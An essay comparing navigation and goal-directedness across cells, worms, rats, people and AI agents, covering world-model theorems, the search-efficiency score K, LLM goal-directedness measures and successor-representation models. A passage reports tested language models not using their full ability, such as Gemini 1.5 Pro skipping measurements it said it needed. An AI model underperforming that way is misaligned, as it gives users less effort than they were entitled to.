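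*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. It treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. An observer chooses which joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the pair never leaves once in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. According to the theorem, these beliefs always update consistently with what the agent senses. For a thermostat with the heater on, the belief would be that the room is at one of the temperatures at which the heater can be on within the set.

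A doorstop qualifies too. It has only one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief, roughly that everything is as it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different ones. The theorem therefore supports the descriptive reading, because it guarantees that any regulator can be described in this way but doesn't show that two regulators work alike.

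### What an agent reveals by its bets

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove something about world models in the full sense. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Somebody gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can estimate every P with an error of at most

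√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of success. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. The same test works for every action in every state.

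For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. It sets no limit at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in one step even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

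The assumption that an agent is good at every goal matters in theory, though. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can satisfy it for goals of every depth if its choices depend only on the goal and its present state. If an agent's chance of getting through one step is 99% of the best possible, its chance of reaching a goal that requires the step 500 times is less than 1% of the best agent's. The paper's own theorem is about individual steps, and it says that an agent that does well on goals that test a particular step must have an accurate model of that step. A shopping agent could therefore understand the login page and the checkout and be completely wrong about the rest of the website.

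*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. An agent can therefore have the knowledge the theorem requires but hardly navigate. For example, an agent that sees nothing only needs to know which bet to make at the start. Because there is no time limit, it can then wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times.

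Cifuentes adds that if the goals were about the agent's observations rather than the true state of the world, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world. If Yin is right that organisms control their own perceptual inputs, then animals' goals are about their observations, and the theorem may not apply to them.

### Memory, and when two memories must match

The goals in these theorems come from outside the agent, so an experimenter can change them and see what the agent does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told their task. Anything such an agent knows about the world has to be in its memory of what has happened so far.

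*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the clearest result about memory. Suppose a rat hears a tone before entering a corridor on half of its trials. Food is on the left in 90% of trials with the tone and on the right in 90% of trials without it. The corridor looks the same in both cases. A rat that remembers whether it heard the tone can find the food on 90% of trials. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to use the same rule for both and will succeed only 50% of the time. So the memory of any agent that does well on such tests must differ between the two cases. The result requires only a good average score, and it also covers agents that choose at random.

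The same paper contains the result that comes closest to what the mechanistic reading needs. Suppose two agents face the same family of tests, their errors on those tests shrink towards zero, and neither remembers any distinction the tests don't require. Then there is a one-to-one correspondence between the states of their memories. The theorem doesn't depend on what the agents are made of, so it would cover a rat and a computer program that met its conditions.

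Those conditions are hard to meet, because rats and programs rarely face the same tests and both surely remember more than any one set of tests requires. Agents with a single goal have much less need to be alike. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) shows that several different minimal sets of distinctions can each be enough to reach one goal. Someone walking home, for instance, can find the way either by reading the street names or by counting the turnings. The memories that Nayebi describes have to match because the agents must do well on a whole family of tests, not just reach one place.

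### Success without the expected structure

A lookup table is the classic counterexample to arguments that infer inner structure from behaviour. A table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history would meet the conditions set by Richens and colleagues, so an experimenter could work out the probabilities from its entries, even though nothing in the table makes predictions. Richens and colleagues accept the general point, since they say the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

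A full table would be impossibly large. In a world of 20 states and five actions, there are up to 2 × 10²¹ different histories after ten moves, even before counting goals. A real agent has to compress the table, and a world model is a very good way to do so. This is a reasonable argument for expecting capable agents to contain and use world models, but it relies on facts about storage and learning that are not part of the theorem. It also doesn't establish what form the compression takes.

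If the goal never changes, a navigator can be much simpler. *Visuospatial Navigation without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (Govoni and Romanczuk, 2025) simulated agents in a square arena with four distinguishable walls and a hidden circular target. In the basic version, an agent could see only which wall lay in each of a few directions. A small neural network with no memory of earlier views used this information to set the agent's turn and speed. An evolutionary algorithm favoured the networks that reached the target fastest.

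The agents learned two strategies for reaching the target from random starting points. Some travelled in straight lines and made a sharp turn when the corners of the arena appeared at particular angles. Others moved in loops that drifted towards the target. The best agents of each type did about equally well, but errors in the visual angles disrupted the first strategy much more than the second. When Govoni and Romanczuk added information about distance, a third strategy emerged, in which agents went almost straight to the target.

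None of this contradicts the world-model theorem, because these agents had only one goal. But many researchers have assumed that reaching a hidden place from anywhere in an open arena, a textbook example of navigation, requires a map. The two basic strategies also show that agents with the same body, senses and training can succeed by different mechanisms.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models became good at giving routes, but the street map reconstructed from their answers bore little resemblance to the real one. Their route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A reader could reasonably conclude that the models had learned to navigate the city without learning its layout.

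*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) revises that conclusion for the model trained on random walks through the city. The researchers found a "highly faithful internal map" of intersections and streets inside the model, and they showed by intervening on the map that the model uses it to navigate. The model's failures may therefore come from the processes that track its position on the map and guide it from there.

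The original experiment remains good evidence that an agent can give good routes on ordinary trips without being competent in general. But behaviour can suggest more internal structure than an agent has, as when a lookup table seems to make predictions, or less, as when this transformer seemed to have no proper map. Richens and colleagues anticipate the second problem, noting that their method may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

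### What a cell, a rat and an AI agent would have to share

A bacterium that adapts exactly and robustly must contain an integrator. But the world-model theorem doesn't apply to it, because its goal is built in and nobody can offer it a choice of bets.

That theorem, which covers agents with many goals in an unchanging world, doesn't fit the rats either, since they had one goal, finding chocolate milk, in an arena that kept changing. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt is much closer to the rats' task. They proved that an agent that does well across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of causes and effects. But the rats usually needed practice on each layout, and the theorem doesn't establish how much an agent that needs such practice must know.

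An AI agent comes closest to meeting the conditions of the world-model theorem because its prompt can set many different goals. But its abilities are uneven, so the step-by-step version by Lu and colleagues suits it better, and that version implies a world model that is fragmented in a similar way. An agent that repairs code may also have something like an integrator outside the language model, because its edits accumulate in the file and it keeps editing until the tests pass. The comparison is loose, since an edit can make the code worse and its size doesn't depend on the number of failing tests.

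Memory is the best candidate for a structure that the bacterium, the rat and the AI agent all need. A bacterium can't tell from a single reading whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, so it needs the trace of earlier readings that its methyl groups provide. Nayebi's argument about the two histories applies here by analogy, though a bacterium doesn't place bets. The rat needs to remember where it found the milk, and the AI agent needs a record of which edits it has tried. The requirement excludes the mercury droplet, which neither has nor needs such a record.

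Memory is still a very broad category. It covers both a few seconds of sugar readings and a long history of edits, regardless of how any of the three stores or uses what it remembers. Not every navigator needs memory. The amoeba *Dictyostelium* appears to compare concentrations across its own body, so it can detect which way the concentration rises without remembering earlier readings. Govoni and Romanczuk's simulated agents could find their target from their current view alone. Climbing a chemical gradient requires memory in a bacterium but not in an amoeba, so the need for memory depends on a navigator's senses as well as its task.

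## Comparing competence across cells, worms and AI agents

Two systems that both have a memory, or any other part that navigation requires, can still differ greatly in how well they navigate. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a score, *search efficiency* or K, that is meant to measure this skill in any system and any space. It compares the resources a system uses to reach its goal with those a random search would use. By their estimates, an amoeba scores about 2 and a flatworm about 21.

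### Five parts and a ratio

Chis-Ciure and Levin extend Newell and Simon's idea of a problem space and describe it with five parts:

- The *states* are the configurations the system can be in, including its starting and goal states.
- The *operators* are the moves between states, each with a cost.
- The *constraints* rule out moves that are physically impossible.
- The *evaluation* gives each state a number for how good or bad it is for the system.
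- The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the system looks.

For the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, the states are about 500 patches of the cell's outer layer. The operators are pseudopods, the temporary bulges the cell crawls with, and the constraints include the tension at which a bulge stalls. The evaluation is the energy the cell uses per unit distance. The horizon is one step, because cyclic AMP, the chemical the amoeba follows, takes only about 0.3 seconds to diffuse across the cell.

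The score is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the average cost for the system to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average cost for a searcher that picks at random among the permitted moves. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means a tenfold saving.

The two worked examples use very little of the five-part description. Both measure cost in seconds, not energy, and the amoeba's K depends on its position in the dish, not on the patches of its outer layer. Neither score uses the horizon, so they avoid a questionable estimate. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the flatworm a horizon of about 22,000 steps because its stem cells spend six hours in one phase of preparing to divide, and they interpret this as greater predictive depth. But a system can respond slowly without predicting anything, as a shower with a long pipe does when someone turns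 the tap.

### How fast does an amoeba crawl?

In the first example, an amoeba has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths, up a gradient of cyclic AMP. A cell wandering at random takes about L²/D to cover a distance L, where D measures how quickly wandering cells spread out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, the random journey takes about 17,500 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the directed journey at 100 seconds, so the amoeba is about 175 times faster than it would be wandering at random, and K is about 2.2.

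Chis-Ciure and Levin's figure of 100 seconds for an amoeba to travel 100 micrometres implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute. In *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy*, Skoge, Wong and colleagues (2016) raced cells from 14 laboratories through a millimetre-long maze of narrow channels, with an attractant at the exit. The *Dictyostelium* cells that finished averaged only 8 micrometres a minute, and the faster human cells, which resemble the white blood cells called neutrophils, averaged 18. At 8 micrometres a minute, an amoeba needs 750 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, which lowers K to 1.4. (This recalculation and those that follow are not in Chis-Ciure and Levin's paper.) Chis-Ciure and Levin's own description of the amoeba also suggests that 100 seconds is too short. They describe it extending a pseudopod of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds,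 so the journey would take 500 seconds even if every pseudopod carried the cell forward by its full length.

The estimate for the random journey is uncertain too. Chis-Ciure and Levin take D from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021), which reports a value of 40.2 in air with 0.4% oxygen but 19.2 in ordinary air. Using the lower value makes the random journey longer and raises K to 1.6. An amoeba that wanders less far in a given time therefore gets a better score, provided it climbs the gradient at the same speed.

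The cells in these measurements were also in different conditions. Skoge and colleagues starved their amoebae for five hours before the race, while Cochet-Escartin and colleagues used amoebae that were still growing and dividing. Starvation triggers the amoebae's development, and *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis* (Amselem, Theves and colleagues, 2012) notes that they become more mobile in the first hours of that development. A fair estimate of K would require measuring both journeys in the same cells.

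The size of the dish matters even more. Suppose the amoeba starts against the closed end of a narrow channel, with the food at a distance L of 100 micrometres. A random journey to the food then takes L²/2D on average. Moving the closed end back by a distance W makes the average random journey 1 + 2W/L times as long, because the cell can now wander behind its starting point. An extra millimetre of channel makes it 21 times as long and adds 1.3 points to K, even if the amoeba still crawls straight to the food. In an endless channel, the average random journey time and K are both infinite.

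### What the worm's 21 points measure

The second example is the flatworms that regrew their heads in barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin start from the 2019 finding that about 2,700 genes changed their activity, and suppose that survival requires changing the activity of ten particular genes among them. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one set every 30 hours, about the time between divisions, trying every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

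The first of these times is purely a calculation, since nobody has observed a worm searching at random, and it determines nearly the whole score. For example, a worm that took ten times as long to recover, just over a year, would still score 20.

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider 21 a minimum, partly because their random searcher chooses only among genes that the worms changed. If it chose among all 138,026 genes in their data, K would be 38. But Kapsetaki and colleagues more recently counted only 132 changed genes, which gives a K of 8 by the same calculation. This method gives a lower score to a worm that survives by changing fewer genes, although most people would call the more precise response more skilful.

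The calculation also assumes that getting nine of the ten genes right is no better than getting none right. A four-dial bicycle lock works this way and can take 10,000 tries to open, but if each dial clicked at the right digit, 40 tries would be enough. Suppose that each right genetic change similarly makes a cell slightly healthier. Testing 2,700 genes one after another, at 30 hours each, would take about nine years, which gives a K of 2. If 100,000 stem cells shared the work, they could test every gene in one 30-hour round. Even if the worm could keep only one right change per round, it would finish in ten rounds, or 12.5 days. The real worms took three times as long, so their K would be −0.5.

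Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that a searcher that uses feedback is no longer searching at random, and that using feedback is exactly the skill they want to measure. That is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it makes the worm's 21 points less impressive, because most of them would then come from using feedback at all, which a thermostat also does.

*From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023) also points out that flatworm cells turn over too slowly for blind trial and error. This is a good argument against a search through whole sets of ten genes, but a weaker one against a search in which cells get feedback on single changes. Cells have time for about 30 rounds of division in 37 days, and they can also change the activity of their genes without dividing. An experimenter could test whether single changes help by switching on one gene from the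 adapted heads, such as the TRPM gene, in worms that have never been exposed to barium. If the heads of these worms last longer in barium, single changes do help. If no single change helps, the search is more like opening a combination lock that doesn't click when one digit is right.

The same distinction affects another advantage that Chis-Ciure and Levin claim for K, which is that the scores of separate stages add up. They add up only when the costs of the stages multiply, as the settings of a silent lock do. Suppose instead that a task has two stages, done one after the other, and each takes a random searcher 1,000 seconds and the system 10 seconds. Each stage has a K of 2. The whole task takes the random searcher 2,000 seconds and the system 20, so its K is also 2, not 4.

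### A protein outscores the worm

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often within a second. In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many for it to find the right one by trying them at random. In 1992, Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi analysed a smaller case, a chain with 100 links that can each take three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds. If the protein folds in one second, its K is about 35, 14 points more than the worm's.

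Zwanzig and colleagues explained the protein's speed with a small energy penalty, U, for each link in a wrong position. In their model, the folding time depends mainly on

(1 + 2e^(−U/kT))¹⁰⁰,

where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Without a penalty this equals 3¹⁰⁰. With a penalty of only 2kT per link, it falls to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, a saving of 37 powers of ten. The links are like dials that click.

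The protein doesn't need to store a target shape or compare its present shape with one. Chis-Ciure and Levin might still place it on their scale, since they suggest that cognition could begin below the level of the cell, in networks of molecules or even in materials. But few people would accept that each protein in the worm is a more intelligent searcher than the worm itself.

A better reply uses their rule that the random searcher must face the same permitted moves and costs as the system itself. K is 0 if the forces on the chain are part of the problem space, because they then act on the random searcher too and it folds as fast as the protein, but K is 35 if the forces are part of the protein's policy. The same choice arises for the worm, where someone has to decide whether the chemical links between its genes are part of the problem or part of the worm's skill at solving it.

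| System | Random searcher | Time for random search | Time taken | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba (published) | Wanders at 30 to 40 µm² a minute | 17,500 s | 100 s | 2.2 |
| Amoeba | The same | 17,500 s | 750 s | 1.4 |
| Amoeba | Wanders as in ordinary air | 31,250 s | 750 s | 1.6 |
| Worm (published) | Tries sets of ten from 2,700 genes | 6 × 10²⁷ s | 3.2 × 10⁶ s | 21 |
| Worm | Tries sets of ten from 132 genes | 3 × 10¹⁴ s | 3.2 × 10⁶ s | 8 |
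| Worm | Gets feedback, one gene at a time | 3 × 10⁸ s | 3.2 × 10⁶ s | 2.0 |
| Worm | Gets feedback, many cells at once | 1.1 × 10⁶ s | 3.2 × 10⁶ s | −0.5 |
| Protein | Tries every shape | 5 × 10³⁴ s | 1 s | 35 |
| Protein | Feels the same forces | 1 s | 1 s | 0 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. In their example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a random search could vary the connection strengths, the firing rates or whole firing sequences, and each choice would change K by many points. They consider it a strength of K that scientists must state such choices openly. They also ask sceptics what would count as cognition if the efficiency that K measures does not. Judging by the protein, though, a high K can simply reflect how badly a random search would do.

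An AI agent's K also depends on which options the random searcher picks from. Suppose an agent fixes a program on its first attempt by writing a new 20-token line. If the random searcher picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lines. If only one works, the agent's K, counted in attempts, is 100. If the random searcher picks from a list of 200 sensible edits instead, K is 2.3, about the same as the amoeba's published score.

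### How much of its ability a model uses

The measures that researchers have built for AI agents mostly ask something narrower than K does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how able a model is from how fully it uses its ability on the task it has been given. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result).

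Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would average 18 if it used all its measuring skill. If it actually averages 17, its GD is 2/3. A model that measures poorly can therefore still have a GD of 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

In the tower task, the blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Models could measure each block any number of times. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 measurements reduces the error to 0.2. To assess each model's capability, Everitt and colleagues first had it estimate only the height of one block, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task with errors of that size. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly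 equal height, sometimes while the software replaced a fifth of their moves with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

The tests took place in March and April 2025 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the scores are out of date. Most of the models did not use their full ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it to its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which is some evidence that GD measures a lasting trait.

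GD assumes that a model shows its full ability on the small tasks and has no other goals. A model trained to finish quickly may stop measuring because it is also pursuing that goal, much as a hungry animal may search less thoroughly to save energy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption may fail.

A model can also fail because its internal map of its surroundings is wrong. Arghal and colleagues examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on their grid worlds. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, its map of its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map.

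That figure probably overstates how often the model was acting sensibly on a false belief. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so many bad moves will look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. In a maze, there is usually only one optimal move. The map could explain 88.4% of wrong moves on nearly open grids and 37.4% on the most maze-like ones, as one would expect if chance played a part. The model may also not use the map to choose its moves, since changing the internal activity at a single layer did not change them.

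### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is legitimate to say a system has a goal when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of each choice) − ln(1/n)],

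added up over all the system's decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. The predictions come from a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some level of competence and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The investigator chooses whichever level of competence predicts best.

The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The maximum for one choice between two options is 0.69, which a mouse scores if it always goes to the cheese or always avoids it, because both behaviours are equally predictable.

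MEG would give an amoeba that turns towards its food 80% of the time the same score as the mouse, and likewise an AI agent with the same record. In this sense, it puts cells, animals and AI agents on one scale. But a ball that always rolls to the lower side scores 0.69, higher than the mouse, if an investigator treats its direction as a decision. This is because MEG compares the goal with random guessing, not with the best explanation that leaves goals out. Gravity and the slope are enough to predict everything about the ball that the "goal" predicts.

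Scores also grow with the number of decisions and options. A hundred choices by the 80% mouse score about 19 in total, while a single perfect choice scores at most 0.69. If each token an AI agent writes counts as a decision among 100,000 options, the maximum is 11.5 per token, compared with 1.39 per step in a grid with four directions. Dividing the score by its maximum would remove this effect, and the mouse would then get 0.28 however many choices it made.

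MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as the goal. A system may also score low because it is pursuing a goal that the investigator did not measure. In one of their tests, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because an agent could more easily succeed by luck. K also falls when the target is easier, because a random search finds it sooner.

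### What a common scale would need

K does work well for comparing two systems on the same problem. Their random baselines are then identical and cancel out, leaving

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁).

When two searches solve the same problem, the difference in K depends only on the resources each one uses. Comparing them could show, for example, whether a worm learns from barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that adapted worms lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and that barium then destroys their heads again within 24 hours. If the worms regrew tolerant heads in half the original time, K would rise by 0.3, and calculating that rise would not require an estimate of how long a random search takes. When the problems differ, the difference in K also depends on the random-search baselines, and with numbers like the worm's, they determine almost all of it.

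The natural way to compare different systems is to give them the same task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a test of how strongly people and language models stick to a goal when better ones are available. On a scale where higher scores mean more persistence, people averaged 3.17, GPT-5 4.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49. GPT-5 persisted more than people did but completed slightly fewer goals, 36.7 against 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, which was too few changes to calculate a score.

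More persistence isn't always better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) treats "blind goal-directedness" as a fault in AI agents that operate computers. It scores separately whether an agent showed an undesired intention and whether the agent carried it out.

Even on a shared course, the ranking can depend on the measure used. In the race that Skoge and colleagues organised, the team with the most cells among the first 100 finishers won. A strain of the amoeba *Dictyostelium* came first with 48, ahead of a strain of human cells with 19. The human cells moved faster but followed the gradient less accurately than the winning amoebae. The organisers also had to give each kind of cell its own attractant and temperature, so the conditions were only roughly equal.

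A common scale also needs a way to score failures. K uses the average effort needed to reach the goal, so if even a few individuals never reach it, the average is infinite and the score is meaningless. The published K for the worm covers only worms that recovered. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a score that avoids this problem by dividing the smallest number of turns that could solve a problem by the number the model used, and giving zero for a failure. A model scores 0.25 if it takes 20 turns to solve a problem that could be solved in 5. This score doesn't require a random searcher for comparison, but it does require knowing the best possible solution, which is unknown for a worm in barium.

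*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes separate measures for autonomy, goal-directedness, intelligence and other qualities, and rejects a single score for agency. It predicts that machines, cells and groups of cells will occupy different regions of the space defined by these measures. That seems more useful than one ranking, since an amoeba and an AI agent can each be better at different things. But each measure still needs a shared task and agreement on what counts as part of the system. For an AI agent, investigators would have to decide whether to score the language model alone or together with its tools. They would also have to decide whether to count the resources used to train it, just as they would with an amoeba's evolution.

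Researchers could now run a fair but narrow contest between an amoeba and a language model. They could copy the maze from the amoeba race as a grid, give the model only the attractant concentration at its current position, and count the wrong turns each makes. The model might not win, because language models tend to do badly when given only part of a grid and often revisit the same places. Arghal and colleagues found this even with the leading models they tried, which is partly why they gave their model the whole grid.

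## Whether one algorithm fits different navigators

Different ways of choosing a route lead to different mistakes, so if rats, people and programs get lost at the same places in the same maze and recover in the same way, they may be using the same algorithm. Comparing how they get lost and recover tests the mechanistic reading more directly than any score does.

### Rats, people and three learning programs

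De Cothi and colleagues put 18 people in a virtual-reality copy of the maze where rats had crossed a changing floor to reach chocolate milk. The layouts, starting points and time limit were the same. The participants looked for a hidden gold star worth real money. Virtual fog let them see only the neighbouring units of floor and a black wall they could use to orient themselves. The researchers also ran three kinds of learning program in a simulation of the maze.

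The programs differ in what they store. Suppose that four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring, with a door between each room and the next, and that there is milk in D. A *model-free* learner stores a number for each move from each room, such as a high one for going from A into D, and picks the move with the highest number. It has no record of how the rooms connect. A *model-based* learner stores which doors are open and works out the shortest route whenever it has to choose. The third learner uses the *successor representation*, a stored table of how often it can expect to visit each room from each other room. If it chooses doors at random, and a visit counts half as much for each extra step it takes to get there, the table is:

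| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 |

These numbers add up the chances of being in each room now, after one step, after two steps and so on:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where T holds the probability of each single step, I stands for the present visit and γ is the discount, here ½. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* uses the same formula to work out what brain activity should look like if the brain stores such a table. To choose a door, the learner multiplies each neighbouring room's expected visits to D by the value of the milk. If the milk is worth 6, rooms A, B, C and D are worth 2, 1, 2 and 7, so the learner always moves towards the milk.

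If someone moves the milk to C, the table of visits is still correct. As soon as the learner finds it there, the values become 1, 2, 7 and 2. The model-based learner also adapts at once, but the model-free learner has to correct its numbers by trial and error.

Closing the door between A and D is harder for the successor representation. With the milk in D again, a learner in B should now avoid A, which has become a dead end, but the old table rates A and C equally. The learner corrects the table as it walks. After each step from a room s to a room s′, it changes the row for s by

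M(s) ← M(s) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′) − M(s)],

where 1ₛ counts the visit to s and α is the learning rate. If α is ½, one walk from A to B lowers the value of A from 2 to 1.25, and C then looks better. The model-based learner can replan as soon as it has seen the closed door.

De Cothi and colleagues made each program follow the path that a rat or person had taken, learning along the way, and calculated the probability it gave to each move. The successor representation gave the best predictions on 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's. The model-free learner did worst for both species. When the programs chose their own routes, the successor representation's routes were again the closest to the real ones overall. Model-free programs tended to stay near the blocked route, and reached the goal less often as the starting points on each layout got harder.

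People differed from rats mainly when a layout was new. In the first five trials on each layout, people's paths were closest to the model-based learner's, and in the last five they were closest to the successor representation's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes effort, so people may stop doing it once they have learned good enough routes. People also reached the goal more often than rats and took more efficient routes, though rats did better on three of the 25 layouts. The rats spent more time along the edges, perhaps to stay safe from predators, a risk that none of the programs included.

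The model-based learner reached the goal more often than the other two but wasn't the best match for either species, which is a good reason to compare paths as well as success rates. However, the successor representation's lead over the model-based learner is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Its log-likelihood was higher by 538 for people and 225 for rats. If these are totals over all 250 trials for every participant, an average trial was about 13% more probable under the successor representation for people and about 11% for rats.

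A different kind of planner might remove that difference. The model-based program found the shortest route through everything it knew, but a rat that plans only a few steps ahead, or forgets some of the gaps in the maze, could look more like the successor representation than like a perfect planner. The rats could also see more of the maze than the people could, which may favour the successor representation. The experiment also never moved the milk, which is the change that best separates the successor representation from model-free habit.

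Some evidence from the brain fits the successor representation. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023) showed people four items, A, B, C and D, in a fixed order at different places on a screen. Once people knew the sequence, seeing B alone activated the parts of the visual cortex that respond to the locations of C and D, but not the part that responds to the location of A.

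The evidence from rats is less clear. Many researchers think the table is in the hippocampus, in *place cells*, which each fire when the animal is in a particular place. If so, closing a door should change their firing. But de Cothi and colleagues cite recordings from a real four-room maze, in which blocking doorways hardly changed the place cells' maps. The new layout did change *replay*, in which place cells fire in sequence as if the animal were running along a route. That looks more like model-based search.

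A successor table can also just summarise behaviour. *Experience-dependent emergence of multi-scale spatial organization during foraging in freely moving marmosets* builds one from monkeys' visits to food dispensers and uses it to show that a monkey's current location helps predict its next several visits. This doesn't show that the monkey stores such a table, because someone could also build one from the movements of a bus, which stores none.

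### Virtual odours

In *Endotaxis*, Zhang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) propose an algorithm that would apply both to navigating mazes and to following chemical gradients. They argue that all animals that move can follow a smell to its source, so evolution could have reused this ability by giving the brain internal "virtual odours" that get stronger near a remembered place. If so, a mouse heading for water and a bacterium heading for sugar would share the rule of trying a move and keeping going if the signal improves.

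The idea came from mice in a labyrinth with 63 junctions. The mice learned where to find a reward after a single visit. They could also leave by a direct route on their first attempt, without retracing the side trips they had made on the way in. The proposed circuit would do this in six steps:

1. At each place, a *point cell* fires and activates a matching *map cell*.
2. When the animal moves between two neighbouring places, the connection between their map cells switches on. The connections gradually come to copy the layout of the maze.
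3. Activity spreads from the map cell for the present place to its neighbours, and weakens with each connection.
4. When the animal finds water, a *goal cell* stores the pattern of map activity at that place.
5. Anywhere else, the overlap between the present pattern and the stored one determines how strongly the goal cell fires. This is the virtual odour.
6. At each junction, the animal samples the neighbouring places and moves to the one where the virtual odour is strongest.

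Let u mark the present place, let W be 1 for each pair of connected places and 0 for the rest, and let g be the gain, or sensitivity, of the map cells. The map activity is then

v = g(u + Wv), or v = g(I − gW)⁻¹u.

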